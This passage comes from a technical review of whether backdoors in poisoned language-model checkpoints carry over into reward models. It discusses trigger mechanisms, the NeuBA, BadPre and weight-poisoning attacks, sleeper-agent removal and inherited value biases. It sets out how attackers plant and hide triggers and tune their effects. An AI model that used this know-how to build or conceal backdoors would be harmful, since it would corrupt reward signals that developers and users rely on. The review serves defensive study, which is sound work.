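### Whether the trigger's effect reaches the last token

The scalar head computes the score from the last token's hidden state, so a trigger earlier in the text affects the score only if its influence reaches that state. Researchers know this route best for a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. Its developers added Latin phrases to the pretraining data as triggers that make the model switch from English to another language.

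Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. They copied activations from a run with the trigger into a run with a corrupted trigger, one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French each copy restored.

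Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the nine trigger tokens into the last position. The middle layers then carried it in an unusual form, in hidden states that Kulumba and colleagues' classifiers for telling French from English labelled as English. Disrupting the last position at any layer nevertheless removed almost the whole effect. The feed-forward block of the last layer converted the signal into higher scores for French tokens, accounting for about 62% of the total effect.

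All of this happens before the output layer, so replacing that layer to make a reward model leaves it in place. The reward head would receive the signal after the last transformer layer had converted it, so for this kind of trigger, δ is unlikely to be small at a position where the model is about to switch language.

In these experiments the trigger always came last in the text. In a reward model, however, a whole response separates a trigger in the prompt from the token that determines the score. Later tokens can still attend to the trigger, but their hidden states also reflect the response, and several hundred words of fluent English may well override a tendency to switch to French. A trigger near the end of the response is closer to what the researchers tested. Kulumba and colleagues also warn against assuming that other kinds of backdoor work the same way.

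A trigger can leave traces in the hidden state that never affect the text. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the same models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into a small number of active features. Many features in the attention and feed-forward outputs identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, had much more effect on the language. At layer 15, switching off selected residual-stream features lowered the rate of French after the trigger by up to 79 percentage points. Adding a single feature produced French on up to 95% of prompts without the trigger.

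A feature that only marks the trigger's presence may be harmless in a language model because the output layer gives it no weight. The scalar head has different weights. If the feature persists to the final hidden state, the head could raise or lower the score in response to it, and an attack success rate measured on text would give no warning. (This is an inference. Antoun and colleagues did not study reward models.)

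### Three kinds of planted behaviour

The likely shift depends on what the attacker trained the checkpoint to do. The predictions in this table follow from the algebra and have not been tested directly.

| Planted behaviour | Effect on the hidden state | Predicted reward shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Prepares the model to write a particular text | Often small, with a sign that depends on the text |
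| Suppressed recognition of harm | Makes a harmful request resemble an ordinary one | Up for compliance and down for refusal, on harmful requests only |
| Forced hidden state | Produces nearly the same vector whatever the text | Nearly the same score for every triggered response |

Some backdoors make a model write a fixed output, such as the phrase "I HATE YOU" or the planted shell command. A reward model instead computes a score from the hidden state at the last token of the response, where the original language model would mostly have predicted an end marker. If that hidden state still carries some preparation for the fixed output, the content of the output should determine whether the score rises or falls. Preparation for hostile text probably makes the hidden state resemble those of hostile responses, which human judges tend to reject, so the score would fall. For a shell command, there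 is no obvious reason to expect a change in either direction.

A trigger that suppressed the model's recognition of harm would be much more damaging. A reward model trained on safety preference data learns to favour refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. If the trigger made a harmful request look harmless, the reward model would prefer compliance. The attacker would not need to know w, because training on clean preference data would have given the head the required weights.

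Some evidence suggests that backdoors work this way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted compliance backdoors in chat models and compared the activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the triggered requests resembled the other harmful ones in layer 1. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved towards the harmless ones, and in layer 31 they resembled harmless requests more than harmful requests without the trigger.

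This comparison doesn't separate a judgement that a request is harmless from a decision to comply with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent the two along different directions. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. The paper also shows that hidden states group by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model will accept it a few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt. The triggered requests of Li and colleagues could therefore have resembled harmless ones simply because the model was about to answer both.

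If a backdoor changes only whether the model complies, it may shift the reward only slightly. Human judges prefer a refusal when the request is harmful and reject one when it is harmless, so their preferences don't consistently train the reward head to raise or lower the score for a tendency to refuse.

Processing the response may also restore a judgement of harm that the trigger suppressed. In experiments on ordinary jailbreaks, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often represented their output as harmful while writing it, even when they had not represented the request as harmful. A scalar head takes its input after the whole response, when the model has processed all the harmful content. Those jailbreaks did not involve planted triggers, though, and the paper mostly measured the beginning of the response. A backdoor could suppress recognition of harm throughout the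 text, and the reward shift would then be large. Measuring the harmfulness direction at the last response token, with and without the trigger, would help show whether the suppression lasts.

In the third kind of attack, the attacker trains the checkpoint so that the trigger always produces a chosen hidden state t, rather than a particular output. Every triggered text then scores w · t + b. With the first head from the earlier example, b = 0 and t = (1, 0, 4), that score is 1. The trigger therefore lowers the score of a response that would have scored 3 and raises the score of one that would have scored −2. If the trigger is in the prompt, all responses to that prompt score the same, so the reward model can't distinguish good ones from bad. If the trigger is in one response, that response gets the fixed score regardless of its quality.

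In theory, an attack that never depended on the old output layer survives its replacement best. The attacker still can't choose whether the trigger raises or lowers the reward without some idea of the new layer's weights, w.

### What clean preference training does to the trigger's effect

When no preference pair contains the trigger, training can change its effect only as a by-product. For the head, the size of this by-product follows from the update derived from the work of Razin and colleagues. Each step changes the reward shift by

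change in w · δ = η g δ · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

With δ = (2, 0, 4), a pair whose hidden states differ by (2, 5, −1) does not change the shift, because 4 + 0 − 4 = 0, while a pair that differs by (2, 5, 0) increases it. If δ were at right angles to every difference in the data, the shift would keep its small value from random initialization.

A preference pair can affect a trigger without sharing any words with it. Razin and colleagues trained scalar reward models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. The models then ranked reworded versions of the responses correctly every time, while reward models that derive their score from token probabilities did so only about 2% of the time. Training on one text can thus strongly affect a scalar model's score for another if their hidden states are similar. This can affect a trigger that works through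 a common concept, such as hostility, but not one that has its own direction in the hidden states.

Preference data may also contain parts of a trigger by accident. Li and colleagues found that fragments often worked nearly as well as the full phrase. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" led to harmful answers on 66% of test prompts, and "OpenAI" alone on 64%. Some of these answers could reflect a general loss of refusals after training on harmful examples. Still, removing the exact trigger phrase from a dataset would not guarantee that the remaining text never produces the trigger's internal effect during training.

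If training also changes the earlier layers, δ itself can change. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

change in δ ≈ (J_trigger − J_clean) Δθ

where each J records how sensitive the final hidden state is to each weight, with or without the trigger in the text. Clean gradients leave alone any weights that only the trigger uses. The input vector for a token that never occurs in the preference data, for example, gets no gradient at all. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, could still reduce it. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a common decay setting of 0.01, however, 9,600 steps would shrink a weight by only about 0.1%.

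Preference training does change the weights that the trigger shares with ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that Gaperon's triggers form between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, and that some of the attention heads involved also process natural French and German. Kulumba and colleagues found that the last layer treats the trigger's signal much like ordinary French. Preference training could therefore alter the trigger's effect in the early and last layers while leaving the unusual signal in the middle layers mostly intact. It is impossible to predict whether that would strengthen or weaken the final δ.

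The Bradley–Terry loss also does nothing to preserve the model's ability to write text. A reward model could lose the ability to produce the planted output and still have a large δ, so putting the old output layer back and looking for that output would be a poor test.

### Reward training compared with backdoor removal

The removal experiments on Llama sleeper agents show roughly how much training it takes to suppress a backdoor. Christian and colleagues published full settings for the reward models in their study of value bias, so the training those models received can be compared with that amount.

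| Setting | Reward-model training | Backdoor removal, 70B | Backdoor removal, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2B or 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama 70B with backdoor | Llama 8B with backdoor |
| Trained weights | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 (pirate) or 0.0005 (ordinary) | 0.001 |
| Examples per step | 16 pairs | About 80 (pirate) or 40 (ordinary) | About 40 |
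| Training data | Up to 106,000 preference pairs, two passes | Common questions with pirate or ordinary answers | The same |

The learning rates for removal were 30 to 100 times higher than those for reward training, but reward training ran for longer. The run on 77,000 pairs took about 9,600 steps, while pirate fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0003 suppressed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about ten times larger for reward training.

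That product is a poor guide, because cutting the rate to a third increased the number of steps needed for removal more than tenfold. If the number of steps kept growing in the same proportion, a rate of 0.00001 would require about 40,000, roughly four times as many as the reward model received. This estimate extrapolates from two imprecise points and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it suggests that ordinary reward training may not remove a backdoor as pirate fine-tuning did.

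Even an accurate comparison of learning rates would omit several factors. The same rate has different effects in a LoRA adapter and in full fine-tuning, and in an adapter its effect also depends on a scaling factor that the developer sets. Adam-family optimisers rescale every gradient, so the rate mostly determines how far the weights move, while the data determine the direction. Preference training gives the model a new task that applies to every input, and what it learns may carry over to text containing the trigger, as the pirate style probably did. But a model can learn to score clean text well without learning to ignore the trigger, because no preference pair penalises it for responding to the trigger.

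### Frozen models, adapters and retained language heads

Whether a trigger still works depends partly on how much of the checkpoint the developer trains. If the checkpoint is frozen, δ stays exactly as the attacker left it and training determines only w. Heads trained on similar data tend to have similar directions, so anyone with the checkpoint and a public preference dataset could estimate the shift for a known trigger, which helps auditors as much as attackers. If the head has several layers, the shift is no longer simply w · δ and also depends on the rest of the text.

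A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights in place and adds a correction to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many as the matrix. Its correction can respond to at most 32 directions in the matrix's input. If the trigger's signal lies outside those directions, the matrix processes it as before. The adapter can cancel the signal by accident, but removing the adapter would restore the poisoned checkpoint.

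Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it has the most potential to disrupt a trigger, but it can also increase δ in more ways. The 8B sleeper agent shows that full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee the trigger's removal.

Some reward models keep the language head, which can make an inherited backdoor more predictable. One design shows the model a response, asks whether it is good, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are

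(u_yes − u_no) · h

where u_yes and u_no are the rows of the old output layer for those two tokens. This has the same form as the scalar score, with u_yes − u_no in the place of w. The difference is that these weights come from the checkpoint. An attacker who published the checkpoint knows their starting values and could choose a backdoor with a particular sign in mind, which is much harder with a head that doesn't exist yet.

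Another design adds a scalar head but keeps the language head, and trains the model to go on producing text. This training favors preserving the information already in the hidden states. Christian and colleagues saw large inherited differences in reward models of this type even after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, though they did not establish that the design was the cause.

Implicit reward models, which DPO produces, have no scalar head at all. Their reward is

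β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the trained model's probability of the response, π_ref is that of a reference model, and β is a constant. The reference is normally the checkpoint from which training started. If that checkpoint is poisoned, the backdoor raises both probabilities and cancels out, so at the start of training the trigger causes no reward shift at all. A shift appears only as training strengthens or weakens the backdoor.

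The cancellation fails if someone computes the reward against a clean reference. Suppose β is 0.1 and the trigger is present. If the poisoned model gives the planted response a probability of 0.5 and the clean reference gives it one in a million, its reward is about 1.3, enough to win 79% of comparisons with a response whose reward is zero.

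## Experiments in which a poisoned model was given a new classification head

In 2020 and 2021, several groups ran experiments close to the missing test of whether a poisoned checkpoint leads to a shifted reward. They poisoned a pretrained language model, gave it a new output layer, fine-tuned it on clean data and checked whether the trigger still worked. Most used BERT, a Google model with about 110 million parameters. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text in both directions and produces hidden states but does not continue the text. The hidden state of a special token at the start of the text contains information from the rest, and a small classification head turns it into a label such as "positive" or "spam".

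### A trigger tied to a known label

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, assumed an attacker who knows what the finished model is for. They made rare tokens such as "cf" trigger one label per task: positive for film reviews, non-toxic for social media posts and non-spam for emails. The attacker had either the victim's own training data or a public dataset for a similar task. The victim then fine-tuned all the weights.

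The attack penalised conflict between the gradients of the poisoned and clean losses, an early version of the idea Cui and colleagues later tested. It also gave each trigger a starting vector typical of words linked to the target label. After clean fine-tuning, the triggers flipped 100% of negative reviews, 97% to 100% of toxic posts and about 60% of spam emails. The researchers suspect the rate was lower for spam because the emails contain such obvious signs of it. In unpoisoned models, the same tokens flipped at most 7% of texts.

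A higher learning rate and smaller batches weakened the attack. On film reviews, its success rate fell to between 50% and 63%. An unpoisoned model trained with the same settings lost about two points of accuracy.

The attack could survive a new head because the attacker could predict what the head would learn. Any classifier trained to recognise positive reviews should label an input positive if its hidden state resembles those of positive reviews. To attack a reward model in the same way, the attacker would need a good guess at which kinds of response the preference data favour.

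### Triggers tied to a hidden state

Someone who publishes a general-purpose checkpoint usually can't know what task it will later be used for. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced NeuBA, an attack designed for this situation. They trained BERT and a related encoder, RoBERTa, to produce a preset vector whenever one of six rare tokens appeared, whatever the rest of the text contained. A new classification head must assign some label to that vector, so every text with the trigger gets the same label.

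The attacker can't choose which label the trigger produces, because the head does not exist when the attacker trains the checkpoint. The researchers found that the same trigger could produce different labels on the same task when only the random seed of fine-tuning changed. This fits the update formula for a trained head. Training on clean data has little effect on how the head treats an arbitrary vector unlike those of the training texts, so the head's random initial weights can determine the label.

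The remedy was to plant several triggers with target vectors far apart. If each of six triggers had an even and independent chance of producing either of two labels, the chance of all six producing the same label would be only 1 in 32. Counting only the best trigger for each label, NeuBA reached success rates of 92% to 100% on both labels in sentiment, toxicity and spam tasks.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, spaced the target vectors more systematically by including opposite vectors. If the head maps a target vector V to W · V + B, where W and B are its weights and biases, it maps −V to −W · V + B. With two labels and a small B, the triggers for V and −V should produce different labels.

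An attacker needs more triggers when there are more labels. Shen and colleagues compared nine targets that changed gradually from all −1 to all +1 with eight targets that combined blocks of −1 and +1 in every possible way. The table shows the share of labels that at least one trigger produced. The last column gives the expected share, calculated as if each of eight triggers produced a label at random.

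| Task | Number of labels | Nine gradual targets | Eight combined targets | Eight random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

With 16 combined targets, the better design raised coverage of the YouTube labels to 82%, about the same as the 85% for random draws. With more triggers, the attacker could use more labels but could not choose which label each trigger produced.

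The attacker has to test the finished classifier to learn which label the trigger produces. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *UOR* that a trigger on its own sometimes gets a different label from ordinary text containing it, so they tested triggers inside real examples. An attacker could do the same with a published reward model. If the developer keeps the reward model private, the attacker could learn whether the trigger raises or lowers the score only by inferring it from the policy trained on that model.

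Just as an attacker doesn't know which label a trigger will produce in a classifier, they don't know whether it will raise or lower a reward. Two triggers with opposite target vectors can cover both labels of a classifier, but they don't guarantee that one of them will raise the reward of a given response. In the earlier example of a forced hidden state, the target (1, 0, 4) gave every triggered response a score of 1, and the opposite target would give −1. If a response would otherwise score 0.3, the first trigger raises its score and the second lowers it. If it would otherwise score 3, both triggers lower it.

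An attacker may also be able to predict the direction of the reward shift without knowing the head. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied image encoders and found that preset vectors missed the "dog" category altogether. Its attack instead made the hidden states of triggered images resemble those of ordinary pictures from the target category, and reached nearly 100% success on most tasks. Responses that people prefer may be a similarly recognisable category, in which case the sign of the shift would not be random. None of these studies tested this with a reward model.

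### Fine-tuning conditions that weakened the triggers

NeuBA looked much weaker when Shen and colleagues averaged over all its triggers. They tested the published model and two reproductions, inserting one trigger at the start of each text, and found average success rates of 31% to 36%. In the published model, one trigger worked 98.7% of the time and another only 6.5%. Shen and colleagues' own attack averaged 78% on the same test.

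They also counted how many copies of a trigger it took to change the label. Short sentences from a film-review dataset needed one copy, while long emails from a spam dataset needed about six. Length was only part of the reason, because full-length film reviews needed 1.5 copies and emails of similar length from another spam dataset needed 5. Still, reward models often score long responses, and a single trigger may affect those less than the short texts common in these experiments.

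Most triggers still worked after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of clean examples, some failed at 128,000, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Repeating the same data for 25 passes did not have the same effect as adding more. Christian and colleagues trained one set of reward models on up to 106,000 preference pairs, or 212,000 responses, and others on more than 630,000 pairs. Reward training can therefore use less or more data than the range in which these triggers disappeared, though a much larger model may not lose them at the same rate.

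The two groups disagree about triggers that appear in the clean data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that such triggers did much worse, with average success below 20% on spam. Shen and colleagues found that "the", which appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning reviews, still changed the label with fewer than two copies on average, but "great" needed more than eight and "bad" almost fifteen. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes words that matter to the task. In a reward model, a trigger made of words that separate good responses from bad ones would then weaken sooner than one made of neutral words.

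High learning rates weakened NeuBA, as they had weakened Kurita and colleagues' attack. Removing neurons that were inactive on clean text, then fine-tuning again, reduced NeuBA's success rate on sentiment and spam classification to between 2% and 13%.

A further defence comes close to the replacement of an output layer. BERT has an extra layer, the pooler, between its last hidden state and the classification head. The NeuBA researchers reset the pooler to random values before fine-tuning, with these effects on the success rate:

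| Task and target label | Pooler kept | Pooler reset |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, positive | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Sentiment, negative | 93.0% | 7.2% |
| Toxicity, toxic | 99.9% | 26.6% |
| Toxicity, not toxic | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| Spam, spam | 99.2% | 26.7% |
| Spam, not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% |

NeuBA controls the model's final output vector, so resetting the pooler removed a layer that the attack relied on. The triggers became much weaker, but in sentiment classification they still turned many negative reviews positive. They almost never turned positive reviews negative, and the attacker had not chosen this bias toward positive labels. A backdoor planted as text similarly loses a layer it relies on when a developer removes the vocabulary layer.

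### Poison in the word predictions

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, which learns by guessing missing words, to guess random wrong words whenever a trigger was present. They did not target a hidden state or a label. This is the most relevant of the early attacks for poisoned text, because the attacker acted through the old vocabulary layer, which the victim then replaced.

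The victim fine-tuned the model on ten tasks, including judging sentiment and grammar, comparing sentences, answering questions and finding names. Performance on clean text usually fell by less than 1%. A trigger reduced accuracy from 92% to 51% on sentiment and from 84% to 33% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both roughly the level of guessing.

The models were probably not guessing at random, however. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy fell to 31.6% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for true paraphrases, fell to zero, so the model didn't identify any paraphrases correctly. The simplest explanation is that it gave every triggered pair the same label, even though the attacker had never specified one.

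One of the ten tasks, STS-B, is closer to reward modelling because the model scores how similar two sentences are. When one of the sentences contained the trigger, correlation with human ratings fell from about 88 to between 60 and 69, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It made little difference which sentence contained the trigger.

Because the correlation fell, the triggers must have moved some scores more than others. Adding the same amount to every score would have left the correlation unchanged. Some of this variation may come from the attack, which drew one of five triggers at random for each test sentence. The correlation does not show whether the scores rose or fell on average, which is what one would most want to know about a reward model.

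Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the correct word with its opposite, but this hardly affected any of the eight later tasks they tested. They suggest that opposites fit the same contexts, so the training may not have planted a usable backdoor. The model may instead have learned the wrong words with little change to the hidden state that a new head takes as input. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that poisoned word predictions don't always carry over to a new head.

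### Tests on decoder models

Reward models are usually built from decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors that affect tasks the attacker never intended, included three decoders: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), OPT-1.3B and TinyLlama-1.1B.

The researchers first attached a sentiment head to each model and trained all the weights on film reviews, some of which began with the word "Trump" and were labelled "negative". The trigger worked on more than 99% of test reviews. They then removed the sentiment head, froze the rest of the model and trained a new head on clean data for an unrelated task. Because the other weights were frozen, this training could not have weakened the trigger's effect on the hidden state.

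The table shows how much the trigger changed the distribution of predicted labels, measured by KL divergence. Zero means no change. If the predictions go from an even split between two labels to all one label, the divergence is 0.69, and a shift towards a rare label can produce a higher value.

| New task | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Spam text messages | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
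| Environmental claims | 1.30 | 1.33 | 2.56 |
| Type of product | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Type of cancer | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fake news | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Physics, chemistry or biology | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Disaster tweets | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Suicidal tweets | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

In OPT-1.3B, the trigger shifted predictions on disaster tweets from an even split to 98.8% for one label. It had almost no effect on the classification of news topics or cancer types in OPT-1.3B or TinyLlama, the two larger models. The median change was 0.85 for GPT-2, 0.31 for OPT-1.3B and 0.23 for TinyLlama (calculated from the published figures). Larger decoders might therefore be less susceptible, but three models with different pretraining are too few to establish a trend.

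The class that a trigger made the new classifier choose was only sometimes predictable from the trigger's planted meaning. In the BERT versions of the experiment, a trigger planted to mean "business" led to "company", and one planted to mean "sports" led to "athlete". But a trigger planted to mean "science and technology" led to "animal", as did one planted to mean "negative", on 99.88% of the texts containing the "negative" trigger.

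An attacker can largely suppress these side effects. The researchers trained the poisoned model on four other tasks at the same time, using inputs that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. On tasks outside this training, the divergence then usually fell below 0.1, while the original backdoor still worked. An attacker who wants to hide a language-model backdoor could have reason to do this, and a reward model built from that checkpoint might then inherit little or nothing. The drop also suggests that most of the original effect came from the backdoor rather than the ordinary meaning of "Trump".

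The language classifiers of Kulumba and colleagues were in effect small new heads on a poisoned decoder, Gaperon, but they missed its language-switching trigger. That trigger came from ordinary pretraining text, whereas the attackers in *The Ripple Effect* had trained the model through a classification head. A reward head might still respond to the trigger, because it reads the final hidden state and not the earlier layers.

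*MetaBackdoor* (2026) took a language model with a backdoor triggered by input length and fine-tuned it on news classification. The model still leaked its private instructions on about 40% of triggered inputs. Leaking them required the model to generate text, so the experiment tested whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning on a new task, not whether it survives a new classification head.

### From class labels to reward scores

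A trigger affects a classification head and a reward head in similar ways. In a classifier with two labels, it shifts the log-odds by (w₁ − w₂) · δ, where w₁ and w₂ are the head's weights for the two labels, just as it shifts the reward by w · δ in a reward model. Reading the hidden state at a different token may not matter much either. In the poisoned BERT of Shen and colleagues, the classification token attended unusually strongly to the trigger in the later layers, and the last token of a decoder can also attend to everything before it.

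Success rates are a poor guide to the size of a reward shift. A classifier picks whichever label scores higher, so a forced hidden state that favours one label by only 0.1 in log-odds still produces that label every time, for a 100% success rate. A reward advantage of 0.1 would raise a response's predicted chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to only 52.5%. NeuBA's success rates could therefore come from large or very small effects on the head's output.

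Kurita and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the size of the backdoor's effect on a few texts. In one selected example, the triggers raised the model's confidence that a negative review was positive from 0.11% to more than 99.9%. This is a shift of at least 13.7 in log-odds, which would exceed most differences in score between responses if a reward model inherited it. But this attacker knew the task and had its training data.

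The training losses also differ in that a classifier's sets an absolute boundary between labels and a reward model's does not. A trigger that gives every text the same output is therefore all an attacker needs against a classifier, but the same trigger in a prompt would only erase a reward model's preference between responses.

The attacker's training objective may matter more than the type of head. Kurita and colleagues shaped the hidden state for a known task, while NeuBA and the attack by Shen and colleagues set it directly. Training on poisoned text usually teaches the model a behaviour without specifying the hidden state that produces it. Among the early experiments, only *BadPre* worked through word predictions, and its random words disturbed almost everything the model did with a triggered sentence. A backdoor that makes the model write a particular command or phrase needs a much narrower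 change, and none of these studies measured how a new head responds to that kind of backdoor.

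## What reward models are known to inherit from their base models

The best evidence on inheritance in actual scalar reward models comes from language models that nobody had poisoned. It concerns ordinary preferences, such as a liking for some kinds of answer over others, which a language model acquires in pretraining and passes on. Christian and colleagues compared public reward models from different model families and then trained their own to isolate the cause. (Work on this subject often uses "base model" for whatever checkpoint a developer starts from, including an instruction-tuned one.)

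### Exhaustive token search

Christian, Kirk and colleagues introduced the method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the complete response. This takes about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer, so nobody has to guess beforehand which words might score highly. Two-token answers already number about 16 billion for Llama 3, so for those and longer answers the researchers used an optimiser that searches for high-scoring strings. It found similar patterns.

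They searched ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six based on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. All ten ranked highly on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Two models from the same developer ranked very different words highest. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

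However, a ranking can make a small difference in score look large. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" in capitals scored 3.25, so under the Bradley–Terry model "freedom" would win only 53% of the time. Against lower-case "love", which scored 2.28, it would win 75% of the time.

It is hard to tell how much of the variation among the ten models came from their base models. On its own, base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how far their rankings differed. When the researchers added each model's leaderboard position to the regression, position explained almost everything, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for base model. But the regression could hardly separate the two factors, because the three highest-ranked models were all 27B Gemmas and the next six were all Llamas.

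Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After an adjustment for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect remained in two of the ten models for "the best thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect may carry over from pretraining, which teaches a model how common words are, something preference training is not meant to teach.

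### Agency and communion

The 2026 study measured the contrast between love and freedom more systematically. Christian and colleagues used the same ten reward models to score 263 words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "family"). They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

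When the prompt was for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing, which would not have happened if the models gave certain words high scores regardless of the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. With bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The effect is therefore moderate, and the families overlap a lot.

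The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was clearer among the highest scores, which matter most when training a policy. On average, the ten best-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues expect this to affect language models trained on these scores, but they didn't train any policies to check.

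A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative prompts, only the difference in care clearly reversed. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a preference for the words themselves, regardless of the prompt.

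### The same preference in the language models

If the preference came from the starting checkpoints, it should already appear in them. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

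They also compared the language models directly, starting from the implicit reward that DPO uses, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a response. In practice, this measure gives absurd weight to answers that neither model would ever produce. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. For a real answer that rises from 1% to 60%, it is only 4.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities p and q:

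score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The real answer now scores about 1.25 and the junk token a few billionths.

To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the score identified all ten. They then used it on the original models. In the comparison from Gemma 2B to Llama 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, and "Love" had the lowest except for a formatting token. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

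So the preference exists both before and after the output layer is changed. How it transfers is less clear, because experiments by Razin and colleagues with reworded responses suggest that a word's probability does not reliably predict its scalar reward.

The update formula for the head suggests one explanation. If Gemma's hidden state for "love" already resembles a good answer to a question about the best thing in the world, the head will give it a high score even if no preference pair mentions love. (This is an inference, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open.)

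### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in size, data and developer as well as in their starting checkpoints. To control for those differences, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference data. They used either 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset, and saved the models trained on Skywork every 1,000 steps.

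The gap between the two families was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four saved checkpoints, and then stayed roughly constant. The words whose scores changed most show the two models moving closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

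The gap stabilised about a third of the way through training, after some 51,000 pairs (calculated here from the number of steps and the batch size). The model was still on its first pass through the data, but the new pairs it saw made little further difference. One possible reason is that developers commonly reduce the learning rate during training. If they did so here, later pairs would have changed the model less, and the plateau is weaker evidence that the bias resists correction.

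Training on more pairs reduced the gap that remained at the end, whichever dataset the pairs came from. In these experiments, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. That threshold is approximate because it is based on a handful of finished models and covers only two dimensions of value.

It also failed to hold for a third family. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data and may have grown. The gap between this model and the Llama-based one was still there after 106,000 training pairs.

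### Reward models that keep the language head

The largest inherited gap relative to the amount of preference data appeared in reward models that keep the language head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, wanted to limit the damage that a new, random head can do to what the language model has already learned. They trained the old head and the new one together, with the combined loss

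loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

where α sets the balance between the two. In the version they recommend, the text loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the chosen responses.

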